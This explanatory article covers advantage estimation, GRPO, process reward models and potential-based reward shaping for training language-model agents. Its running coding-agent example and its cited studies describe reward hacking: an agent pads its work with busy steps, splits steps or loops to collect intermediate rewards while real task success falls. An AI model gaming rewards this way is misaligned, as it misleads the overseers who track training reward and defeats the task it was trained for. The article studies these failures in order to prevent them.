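# Intermediate rewards and advantage estimation in reinforcement learning: when step-level feedback helps and when it biases the policy

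## Returns, advantages and the places where an intermediate reward can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to earn more numerical reward. Simulated robots learn to walk this way, and developers of large language models use the same methods to train models to solve mathematics problems, write code and operate computers. In many of these tasks, only the end result is easy to judge, for example by checking a final answer or running a program's tests. An *outcome reward* is given once, at the end of an attempt, for the result that matters.

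An outcome reward gives little information about the steps that led to it. If an agent takes fifty steps and fails, a single zero at the end does not show which step was the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Designers often respond with *process rewards*, which are rewards for intermediate steps. These may come from a hand-written rule, a program that checks an intermediate result, or a *process reward model* (PRM), a learned model that scores the steps of an attempt. A process reward is a *heuristic* when no proof ties it to the final outcome. Process rewards can speed up learning, but they can also teach an agent to collect them instead of finishing the task. Their effect depends partly on the rewards themselves and partly on where they enter the training calculations.

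### States, returns and advantages

In an invented example, a coding agent has to fix a bug, and its first step commits it to one of two routes. On the *repair* route, it finds the faulty function and patches it. This takes 2 steps, and the tests pass with probability 0.6. On the *look busy* route, it opens files, reruns the tests, tidies the formatting and finally tries a patch. This takes 5 steps, and the tests pass with probability 0.2. The outcome reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

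The *state* $s_t$ is the situation before step $t$, and the *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does there. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) or, in a tool-using agent, a whole message or command. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. In the example, the policy is determined by one number, the probability $p$ of choosing repair.

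The *return-to-go* is the sum of rewards from a step to the end of the attempt:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1 because the goal is to improve the whole response. The *outcome objective* $J$ is the expected outcome reward of a policy. For the coding agent, $J = 0.6p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.4p$, so the best policy always repairs.

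Three more quantities compare actions. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected future reward from a state under the current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation after the agent has taken action $a$. The *advantage* is the difference,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

and it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. If the coding agent picks its route by a fair coin, the starting state has value 0.4, repair has an advantage of +0.2 and looking busy has −0.2.

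### The policy gradient and why a baseline is harmless

A policy-gradient method changes $\theta$ a little at a time in the direction that raises $J$. Finding that direction looks hard, because $J$ averages over every attempt the agent might make. The standard derivation, which Lambert sets out, starts by writing $J$ as a sum over attempts $\tau$, each with probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ and total reward $R(\tau)$. The identity $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$ then turns the gradient of that sum back into an average over attempts, which the agent can estimate by making some. Finally, the probability of an attempt is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Only the choices depend on $\theta$, so the environment drops out:

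$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, often called the score, points in the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. Its coefficient determines whether the update moves in that direction and how far. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the return-to-go $G_t$ can replace the full return $R(\tau)$ as the coefficient without changing the average gradient estimate.

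The estimate is still noisy. When rewards are 0 or 1, every successful attempt makes all its actions more likely, including the bad ones, and every failure leaves the policy alone. Subtracting a *baseline* $b(s_t)$, a number that depends on the state and not on the action taken there, reduces the noise at no cost in bias. The proof takes one line:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

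Probabilities always sum to 1, so whatever the baseline pushes up in one action it pushes down in the others.

The coding agent example shows the size of the effect. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of repair. The score is then $1-p$ after repair and $-p$ after looking busy, and the expected update is $0.4\,p(1-p)$, or 0.1 when $p=0.5$. Without a baseline, the estimate from a single attempt has variance 0.09. Subtracting the value, 0.4, reduces the variance to 0.05 and leaves the expected update unchanged. Using the value function as the baseline turns the return-to-go into an estimate of the advantage, and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown, so the agent has to estimate it.

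### Generalised advantage estimation

The estimator that Schulman and colleagues proposed, *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), mixes observed rewards with the predictions of a learned value function, the *critic*. They developed it for simulated walking robots, where many small movements separate an action from its consequences. The building block is the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

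which compares the critic's prediction before a step with the reward received plus its prediction afterwards. If the critic is exactly right, the average of $\delta_t$ is the advantage of the action. If the critic is wrong, so is $\delta_t$.

Adding up several errors makes the estimate depend less on the critic. In $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1}$ the two terms containing $V(s_{t+1})$ cancel, which leaves two observed rewards, a prediction from two steps ahead, and $-V(s_t)$. With $k$ errors there are $k$ observed rewards, and the remaining prediction moves $k$ steps into the future. GAE takes a weighted average over all the values of $k$, with weights proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$, and the average simplifies to

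$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just the one-step error. Its variance is low because it includes the randomness of only one step, but any error in the critic biases the update. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $G_t - V(s_t)$, the return-to-go minus a baseline, so a bad critic increases variance but adds no bias. Values in between trade bias against variance. By contrast, setting $\gamma$ below 1 biases the update relative to the undiscounted goal even if the critic is perfect. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

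Suppose the coding agent looks busy and the tests pass by luck. With an accurate critic and $\gamma = 1$, the first TD error is $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$, the next three are zero, and the last is $1 - 0.2 = +0.8$. At $\lambda = 1$, the choice of route receives +0.6. This credit is undeserved, and only many failed attempts will average it away. At $\lambda = 0$, the choice receives its true advantage, −0.2, every time. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it receives −0.15.

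Now suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.7 after the first busy step because long, tidy transcripts resemble successful ones. At $\lambda = 0$, looking busy gets an estimated advantage of +0.3 and repair only +0.2, so the agent learns to look busy even though the outcome reward has not changed. At $\lambda = 1$, the mistake does not affect the expected update. Schulman and colleagues consider bias "more pernicious" than variance because more samples reduce variance, but a biased estimate can lead the learner to a poor policy however many samples it has.

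The example also shows that a critic already gives feedback on each step. When the only reward comes at the end, every earlier $\delta_t$ is a change in the predicted chance of success. Schulman and colleagues interpret this as reward shaping, in which the agent receives changes in the critic's prediction as feedback. Much of the argument over process rewards is therefore about whether something other than a critic can supply such feedback more accurately or with fewer resources.

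### GRPO: a group in place of a critic

For language models a critic is expensive. It is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, and if only the last token receives a reward it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave these reasons for *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which does without a critic. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ attempts, and attempt $i$, with outcome reward $R_i$, receives the advantage

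$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in the attempt gets this same number. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 attempts per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

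The group mean serves as the baseline, but it includes the attempt's own reward, so it isn't strictly independent of the actions being judged. A leave-one-out mean, taken over the other attempts only, removes this dependence. Lambert shows that the resulting advantages differ only by the constant factor $G/(G-1)$, so subtracting the group mean shrinks the expected update slightly without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, rescales each prompt's advantages by a different amount and gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts have the same outcome.

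Process rewards are appealing in GRPO for two reasons. First, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a good step in a failed attempt is penalized as much as the step that caused the failure. Second, in an *all-fail group*, where every attempt at a prompt gets zero reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens when every attempt succeeds.

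### Two kinds of bias

A process reward can mislead an agent in two ways. *Objective bias* means that the added reward changes which policy scores best, so training can work perfectly and still produce the wrong policy. *Estimator bias* means that the expected update differs from the gradient of the outcome objective, even if that objective is unchanged. The critic that predicted 0.7 was an example of this second kind.

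A better critic, a higher $\lambda$ or a valid baseline can reduce estimator bias, but none of them affects objective bias, because accurate advantage estimates only help the policy optimize the wrong objective more efficiently. To reduce objective bias, the designer has to change the reward or its weight. The four places where a process reward can enter differ in their balance of these two risks.

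### Added to the reward, before summing

The most direct method adds $c$ times a process reward $p_t$ to the reward of step $t$ and then computes returns as usual. An action now gets credit for its own bonus and for every bonus that follows it. Expectations add, so the consequence for the objective is easy to write down. If $K$ is the expected process return, the expected total of the $p_t$ over an attempt, the learner climbs

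$$J(\theta) + c\,K(\theta), \qquad\text{with gradient}\qquad \nabla J + c\,\nabla K.$$

An unbiased estimator equals this gradient in expectation, but the best policy for the sum may differ from the best policy for $J$ unless the added reward has some special structure.

In the example, let each step earn a flat bonus $b$, perhaps because the designer wanted to encourage the agent to keep working. Repair is now worth $0.6 + 2b$ and looking busy $0.2 + 5b$. The preferred route flips when

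$$0.2 + 5b > 0.6 + 2b, \qquad\text{that is, when } b > \tfrac{0.4}{3} \approx 0.133.$$

At $b = 0.2$, repair earns 1.0 and looking busy earns 1.2. If an agent starts by choosing between them with a fair coin and trains to convergence, its average total reward rises from 1.1 to 1.2 while its success rate falls from 40% to 20%. Someone who tracked only the training reward would think the agent was improving. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Below the threshold, at $b = 0.1$, repair still earns more, but by 0.1 instead of 0.4, so the agent has a quarter of the original signal from which to learn the right choice.

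In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) use this entry point for language-model agents. Separate programs check pieces of an attempt, such as an arithmetic equality, a quotation from a source or a version of some code, and assign each score to the step that produced the piece. The step reward is $w$ times the outcome, given at the last step, plus $(1-w)$ times the process score, which amounts to $c = (1-w)/w$. The process scores of an attempt sum to at most 1, which limits how much reward an attempt can gain from padding. For the first 50 updates $w$ is 1. Afterwards the trainer draws it at random between 0 and 1 for each group, so in about half of the groups the process score has more weight than the outcome. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that need several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model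 reached 60.18% accuracy with this method and 57.73% with plain GRPO. The method also produces a non-zero advantage in an all-fail group whenever the attempts differ in their checks. In such a group the advantage comes only from the process reward, and as Xu and colleagues point out, a passed check establishes only the property that it tests.

*DeepSeekMath* includes a process version of GRPO in which a PRM scores each step. The trainer normalises the scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward.

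*SCRIBE* (2026) shows how much the coefficient matters by training a 4-billion-parameter tool-using model with four different weights on the process reward and the remainder on the outcome.

| Weight on process reward | Implied $c$ | MATH500 | AIME25 | BFCL (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 91.0 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
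| 0.7 | 2.33 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

The peak at 0.3 is suspiciously sharp, particularly in the tool-use column, and it comes from one model, so there is little reason to trust its exact position. The drop at 0.7 appears on all three tests. This is what we would expect if $cK$ begins to outweigh $J$, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process reward models (PRMs) can give high scores to solutions that read well at every step but end in a wrong answer, so using a PRM score as an absolute bonus systematically reinforces failures. The paper instead subtracts the average process score of the incorrect attempts from each incorrect attempt's score. One wrong attempt can still score higher than another, but wrong attempts as a group no longer receive a bonus.

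Length is the other obvious weakness, since the coding agent's flip came entirely from 5 being larger than 2. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages the step scores of an attempt instead of summing them, so that a longer attempt earns nothing extra. This works with a flat bonus, because both routes gain exactly $b$ and repair keeps its lead. It is less reliable when scores vary. Two hard steps that score 0.5 each have an average of 0.5, but adding three trivial steps that score 1 raises the average to 0.8. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a similar problem with a reward that combined the average correctness of the steps (40%) with a verdict on the whole solution (60%). The models learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps, and although the training reward climbed steadily, this reward did worst of all the variants tested. *A Survey of Process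 Reward Models* (2025) reports that a method called PURE replaces the sum with the minimum over steps, on the argument that summing leads to the hacking. An extra easy step cannot raise the minimum.

### Added to the advantage, afterwards

A trainer can instead compute the outcome advantage first and add a step term to get $A_i + \alpha\,p_t$. Unlike a term added to the reward, this one does not enter the returns of earlier steps, so it gives credit only to the action at step $t$.

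A flat bonus shows the difference best. If every step of the coding agent gets $+b$ on its advantage, the bonus is a number that does not depend on the action, which makes it a baseline with the sign reversed. Its expected effect is zero. The same $b$ that flipped the agent's preference when it entered the reward now adds only noise, whatever its size. (This holds if the trainer sums over steps. Some versions of GRPO divide each attempt's sum by its length, and then even a flat bonus has an effect, in this case favouring the shorter route.)

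Bonuses that depend on the action push the policy toward the action with the highest immediate bonus in the states it already visits, regardless of where that action leads. The expected update is therefore not, in general, the gradient of $J + cK$, and no simple formula describes the resulting estimator bias. The bias is harmless when the added term is the change in the true probability of success from before the step to after it. The average of that term is the advantage itself, so adding it makes the expected update larger without changing its direction.

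Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tried to approximate that special case. They cut each solution at five points, had the model finish it several times from each cut, and used the fraction of correct completions as the value of the partial solution. Each segment's score was the change in this value, which they centred within the solution, normalised, and added with a weight $\alpha$. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave accuracy within 3 percentage points of outcome-only GRPO, while a weight of 5 lowered it by 12.4 points. So even a signal derived from the outcome can reduce accuracy when its weight is large. Because they centred and normalised the scores, the exact guarantee for a true change in value does not apply to their training.

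*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) adds its process term at the same point. It multiplies two scores for each action, one for correct execution and one for how much the action's part of the attempt contributes to the task. The trainer then standardises these products over all steps of all attempts in the group and adds them, scaled by a coefficient, to the outcome advantage.

### Used as a weight on the outcome advantage

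A more cautious design uses the process signal only to divide an advantage, already fixed by the outcome, among the turns of an attempt. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the advantage $A_i$ of an attempt by a weight $w_{it}$ for each turn. The weights stay within a fixed distance of 1. They are also positive and average 1 over the attempt, so the advantage keeps its sign and its average. For example, if a two-turn attempt has advantage −0.5, weights of 1.2 and 0.8 give the turns advantages of −0.6 and −0.4.

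The weights come from successful attempts at the same task. A model extracts guidance from them, such as the order in which two things must happen, and the trainer measures how much more probable each action becomes when the policy can see the guidance. Actions that the guidance strongly supports get more of the credit in a successful attempt and less of the blame in a failed one. If the score is the same for every step, each step gets a weight of 1 and its credit doesn't change. A group in which every attempt fails produces no training signal, because its advantages are zero and remain zero after weighting. The method therefore lacks the extra signal that Xu and colleagues obtain from such groups.

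This design does not change the objective, but it can still bias the estimate. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantees cover the values of the advantages and that the direction of the gradient can change. In a deliberately bad case for the coding agent, the weight on the first step is 0.5 in successful repairs and 1.5 in failed ones. Repair succeeds with probability 0.6, and with a baseline of 0.4, a success has an advantage of +0.6 and a failure −0.4. The average credit for choosing repair is then $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 1.5 = -0.06$, when it should be +0.20. The average can therefore have the wrong sign even though each attempt's advantage keeps its sign. Real weights should be much better than these, and tighter bounds limit the harm.

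### Used as the baseline or the critic

Finally, the process signal can be subtracted as a baseline or used in place of the value function. For whole responses, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states that a baseline is safe provided it is independent of the sampled response given the prompt. For individual steps, the corresponding rule in Schulman and colleagues allows the baseline to depend on earlier actions and on states up to and including the current one, but not on the action being evaluated.

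This rule is easy to break with a PRM. The score of the solution *before* a step is a valid baseline for that step, however inaccurate the PRM is, but the score *after* the step is not, because it depends on what the agent just did. For example, if a PRM gave the exact success rate of each route and the trainer used it as the baseline, it would subtract 0.6 from the return of each repair attempt and 0.2 from that of each busy attempt. Both routes would then average zero, and the agent would learn nothing.

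The process signal has more influence when it serves as a critic, because GAE with $\lambda$ below 1 adds the prediction for the *next* state to the advantage estimate. The agent then moves toward states that the model scores highly, whether or not they lead to success, which is how the busy route won with a predicted 0.7. Agent-PRM, one of the systems in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, uses a PRM this way in an actor–critic loop for language-model agents (the actor is the policy). The objective is still $J$, and a poor PRM can do less damage as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

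### Four views of what is legitimate

Researchers disagree about which of these additions a designer should allow. The strictest consider only potential-based shaping safe, because adding a reward equal to the discounted change in some function of the state leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Others think that the final outcome is enough of a reward and that the effort of scoring steps is better spent elsewhere in training. A third group wants each step's reward to measure progress, defined as the change in the probability of eventual success, sometimes with a second "prover" policy completing the attempt. The most permissive accept heuristic step scores as long as the outcome remains the main influence on the update.

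## The view that only potential-based shaping is safe

The strictest view of reward shaping grew out of a failure in a bicycle-riding experiment. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride to a goal and gave it extra reward for making progress. Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

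A full circle makes no net progress, so it can earn a positive total only if the reward for moving toward the goal exceeds the penalty for moving away. For example, if each metre toward the goal earns 1 point and each metre away has no penalty, a loop with 5 metres in each direction earns 5 points per lap, for as many laps as the agent can ride. Subtracting 1 point for each metre away would bring the lap's total to zero, and potential-based shaping builds this penalty into the reward.

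### The theorem and its proof

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when an added reward is safe. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that usually expresses how promising the state looks. Distance to the goal with a minus sign would do, and so would the chance that some prover policy succeeds from there. Each step then earns an extra

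$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The shaping reward $F$ is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. By the theorem, adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however badly the designer chose $\Phi$. In the theorem's original setting, the task continues indefinitely, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potential is bounded and stays fixed during training.

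The proof adds up the extra rewards along an attempt:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears twice in the sum, once when the agent enters the state and once when it leaves, with the same discount and opposite signs. These terms cancel, leaving only those for the first and last states. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's choices don't affect this number, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the full ranking of policies, not just which policy is best.

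The same sum, started from any state and action, gives

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

where $Q'$ is the value under the shaped reward. The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best. Individual steps around a circle can still earn positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma points out. What the agent cannot do is raise its total return by going round.

The claim that only this form is safe comes from the theorem's converse. If a designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions or what the original reward is, the potential-based form is the only added reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the original reward by a positive factor and adding a constant. Bahrpeyma warns against reading too much into this. The converse means that any other added reward changes the best policy in some environment, which may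 not be the one at hand.

The coding agent's flat bonus, for example, is not potential-based, but it changes the preferred route only when it exceeds a threshold. A designer who knows the success rates and lengths of the routes can tell whether a bonus exceeds that threshold. Most designers don't know these things, and the strict view is meant for them.

### The closing charge

An attempt at a coding task ends after a few steps, and the discount factor is usually 1, so $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't shrink toward zero. The designer has to remove this term by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a learner can otherwise converge to a different solution.

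Suppose the potential is 0.2 times the number of steps taken so far, a poor choice that rewards activity for its own sake. Repair gains 0.2 on its first step and loses 0.2 on its last, when the potential drops to zero. Looking busy gains 0.2 on each of its first four steps and loses 0.8 on its last. The shaping rewards sum to zero on both routes, so repair is still worth 0.6 and looking busy 0.2.

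If the designer forgets the terminal condition, the final states keep potentials of 0.4 and 1.0, and every step, including the last, earns 0.2. This is the same flat bonus that made looking busy the better route. That bonus is therefore a potential difference without the deduction that the terminal condition would impose on the last step.

This also applies to many rewards besides flat bonuses. A language model's state contains everything written so far, so the running total of any process reward that depends only on the transcript is a function of the state. With $\gamma = 1$, a designer can use that total as the potential, which makes the process reward a potential difference at every step but the last. Its safety then depends on whether the last step subtracts the total. If it does, the process rewards in every attempt sum to zero, so they provide no information to a method that compares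 attempts only by their total reward.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the final potential must also be zero when a trainer cuts an attempt off after a fixed number of steps. For a language-model agent, this would cover limits on turns or tokens. They also explain why adding a constant $c$ to every reward is harmless in a task that never ends but not in one that does. With $\gamma$ below 1, the constant corresponds to a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. In a task that ends, the final potential must be zero, so the last step would have to add $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$, as if the agent kept receiving the constant forever after finishing. Without that larger final reward, a positive constant gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

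### What shaping does to the advantage estimate

The theorem concerns returns, but a policy-gradient learner uses advantages. Suppose that the critic predicts $U(s)$. Under the shaped reward, its one-step error is

$$\delta'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t).$$

Collecting the terms for each state gives

$$\delta'_t = r_t + \gamma\big[U(s_{t+1})+\Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[U(s_t)+\Phi(s_t)\big].$$

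This equals the TD error on the original reward for a critic that predicts $U+\Phi$. GAE is a weighted sum of these errors, so shaping the reward with the potential $\Phi$ gives the same advantage estimate as adding $\Phi$ to the critic, at every $\lambda$.

Potential-based shaping lowers the true value of every state by $\Phi(s)$. Once the critic has learned exactly this shift, so that $U = V - \Phi$, the potential cancels in the TD error and $\delta'_t = \delta_t$. Every advantage estimate is therefore the same as without shaping, even if $V$ is inaccurate.

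At $\lambda = 1$, the shaped return-to-go is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline from the start. A potential of 0.4 in the coding agent's starting state therefore reduces the variance by the same amount as subtracting a baseline of 0.4 did.

At $\lambda = 0$ a bad potential can do temporary harm. For example, the potentials might be 0.4 at the start, 0.6 after the first repair step and 0.7 after the first busy step. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, looking busy gets an estimated advantage of +0.3 and repair only +0.2, the same mistake that an inaccurate critic caused earlier. In time the critic learns that the shaped value of the busy state is $0.2 - 0.7 = -0.5$, and the estimate for looking busy falls to its correct value of −0.2. Until then, the policy updates favor looking busy over repair.

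Wiewiora had found the counterpart for learners without an explicit policy in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (2003). His result concerns tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each state and action. After each step it moves one entry toward the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Suppose two such learners have the same experience, but one receives shaped rewards and starts its table at zero, while the other receives the original rewards and starts each entry for state $s$ at $\Phi(s)$. The second table then starts out higher by $\Phi(s)$. While that difference holds, the errors match, by the same cancellation as above, and both tables change by the same amount, so the difference stays at $\Phi(s)$ throughout training.

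The two learners also behave identically if their choices depend only on how the actions in a state compare with each other. This is the case when they always pick the best action, or when they pick it most of the time and a random one otherwise. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence is not guaranteed for neural networks, where changing one prediction changes others too.

### The optimum is safe, but what about the speed?

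By the theorem, potential-based shaping changes the policy-gradient objective $J$ only by a constant, so it leaves the gradient unchanged at every setting of the parameters. With exact gradients, a learner would follow the same path under any potential. Shaping can therefore help only by improving the estimates, either by reducing their variance or by giving the critic a better start.

A learner that acts on estimated Q-values has more to gain, because high potentials attract it to promising states before it has seen any outcome reward. But the benefit depends on the starting Q-values. Müller and Kudenko tested the value function of the optimal policy, which should be the ideal potential. With this potential, an optimal action earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action earns less. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. When its estimates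 started at 1 or −1, it failed to converge within 100,000 training steps. With high starting estimates, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, while with low ones, the first action it tries looks good and it keeps choosing it. Starting at zero gave fast convergence but a long period of instability, and a starting value 0.01 away from zero removed the instability.

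Perfect guidance can therefore be nearly useless when the learner starts with the wrong value estimates. Müller and Kudenko compensate for these estimates by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. The constant changes how quickly the agent finds the optimal policy without changing the policy itself.

With discounting, the shaping reward for a step is negative if the potential is positive and rises only slightly. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a current potential of 0.5, any increase smaller than about 0.005 produces a negative shaping reward. An agent that makes steady progress in small steps could therefore receive a penalty at every step.

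Bahrpeyma reviews the theory on when shaping speeds up learning. Laud and DeJong (2003) tie the benefit to the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove that particular shaping rewards, combined with a particular exploration method, reduce the amount of experience needed. Neither result implies that an arbitrary potential will help.

So the guarantee covers which policy is optimal, not how long learning takes or how the agent behaves during training. Defenders of the strict view can answer that slow learning is at least visible, while a changed objective may not be, as with the coding agent whose training reward rose while its success rate halved. That is a good reason to prefer the potential-based form, but it is less reassuring when the training budget is small, because a run that stops before the critic has corrected a bad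 potential may still produce a bad policy.

### Potentials that change or depend on the action

Designers often want to revise a potential during training, for example because a model is learning it. Devlin and Kudenko showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) that this is allowed if each step uses the right versions:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t).$$

When the potential changes over time, the shaping reward uses the new state's potential at the moment the agent arrives, and the next step subtracts that same value. The terms still cancel in pairs and leave $-\Phi_0(s_0)$. Müller and Kudenko note that shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to value initialisation.

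If the trainer reuses a stored step and updates its arrival term but not its departure term, the pairs no longer match and the proof fails. Recomputing both terms with the current potential is better, since the shaping is then potential-based at any given moment. But as Bahrpeyma observes, the learner now faces a series of slightly different problems, and how well it handles them is a separate question. He also notes that when the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or policy, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose state includes the learner itself, which does not imply that the original task's optimal policies are preserved.

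Advice about actions, such as "repair is a good first move", can mislead the agent even when it is correct. The natural potential for such advice is $\Phi(s,a)$. The sum now leaves $-\Phi(s,a)$, so the shaped values become $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s,a)$, which lowers different actions by different amounts. If a designer gives repair a potential of 0.5 and looking busy a potential of zero, the shaped values at the start are $0.6-0.5=0.1$ for repair and $0.2$ for looking busy. An agent that picks the higher value then wrongly chooses to look busy. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) fix this by having the agent add the potential back before it compares actions, which restores the values to 0.6 and 0.2. In a policy-gradient method without that correction, the potential would act as an action-dependent baseline, which can bias the update.

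*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to turn any bounded reward into a potential. The agent learns a second value function from that reward with its sign reversed and uses this function as a changing potential. Once the second function settles, the difference $\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$ equals that reward on average. The paper claimed that if the potential starts at zero, the correction is unnecessary because there is nothing to add back, and the optimal policy does not change. This would have made even the bicycle's progress reward harmless.

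In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error. The cancelling sum has to start at the step where the agent is choosing an action, not at the first step of training. Starting from step $t$, the sum leaves $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, the current potential, which is no longer zero. The agent therefore has to add back the current potential, and the initial potential is irrelevant after the first step.

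Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the flaw on a four-square grid. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, and a bad adviser gave an extra reward of 1 for every move away from it. An ordinary learner and one using the corrected method both found the shortest route. A learner using the 2015 method never did, even when the initial rate of random exploration was raised from 0.1 to 0.5. The problem had gone unnoticed because the earlier experiments used only good advice.

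With the correction, however, even an agent with a good adviser learned more slowly than one with no advice. The potential kept becoming more negative for the recommended actions, so the agent added back a lower amount than the values that had shaped its earlier rewards, which discouraged it from taking those actions.

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its Q-values from the original reward and keeps the advice in a separate function. When it chooses an action, it adds the advice to the Q-value with a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its choices eventually depend only on the original Q-values. PIES found the best route despite the bad adviser, and with good advice it beat the unadvised learner on a 20-by-20 grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

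The tasks are small, and the comparison slightly favors PIES because Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast the weight fell to suit the quality of the advice. On the four-square grid, the weight reached zero after 5 episodes for the bad adviser and after 50 for the good one. A designer who already knew the quality of the advice would have little need for the protection. The guarantee also assumes that, once the advice has faded, the agent has enough time and exploration left to undo whatever it learned from the advice.

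### Preserving the optimum without a potential

More recently, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) challenges the view that only potential-based shaping is safe. Preserving optimality requires that the optimal actions in each state stay tied for best and that all others stay strictly worse. Potential-based shaping meets this requirement by shifting the values of all actions in a state equally, but an equal shift isn't necessary. A suboptimal action can receive a larger bonus than an optimal one as long as its total value stays lower.

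Their method, ADOPS, keeps separate value estimates for the original reward and for the bonus. It leaves the bonus alone unless the bonus would change which actions are best, and then adjusts it just enough to prevent that. For a suboptimal action, the limit on the bonus $F$ is

$$F < V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s'),$$

where $E$ marks values of the original reward and $I$ values of the bonus. The first two terms are the gap that the bonus must not close. The other two account for the bonuses the agent could collect elsewhere.

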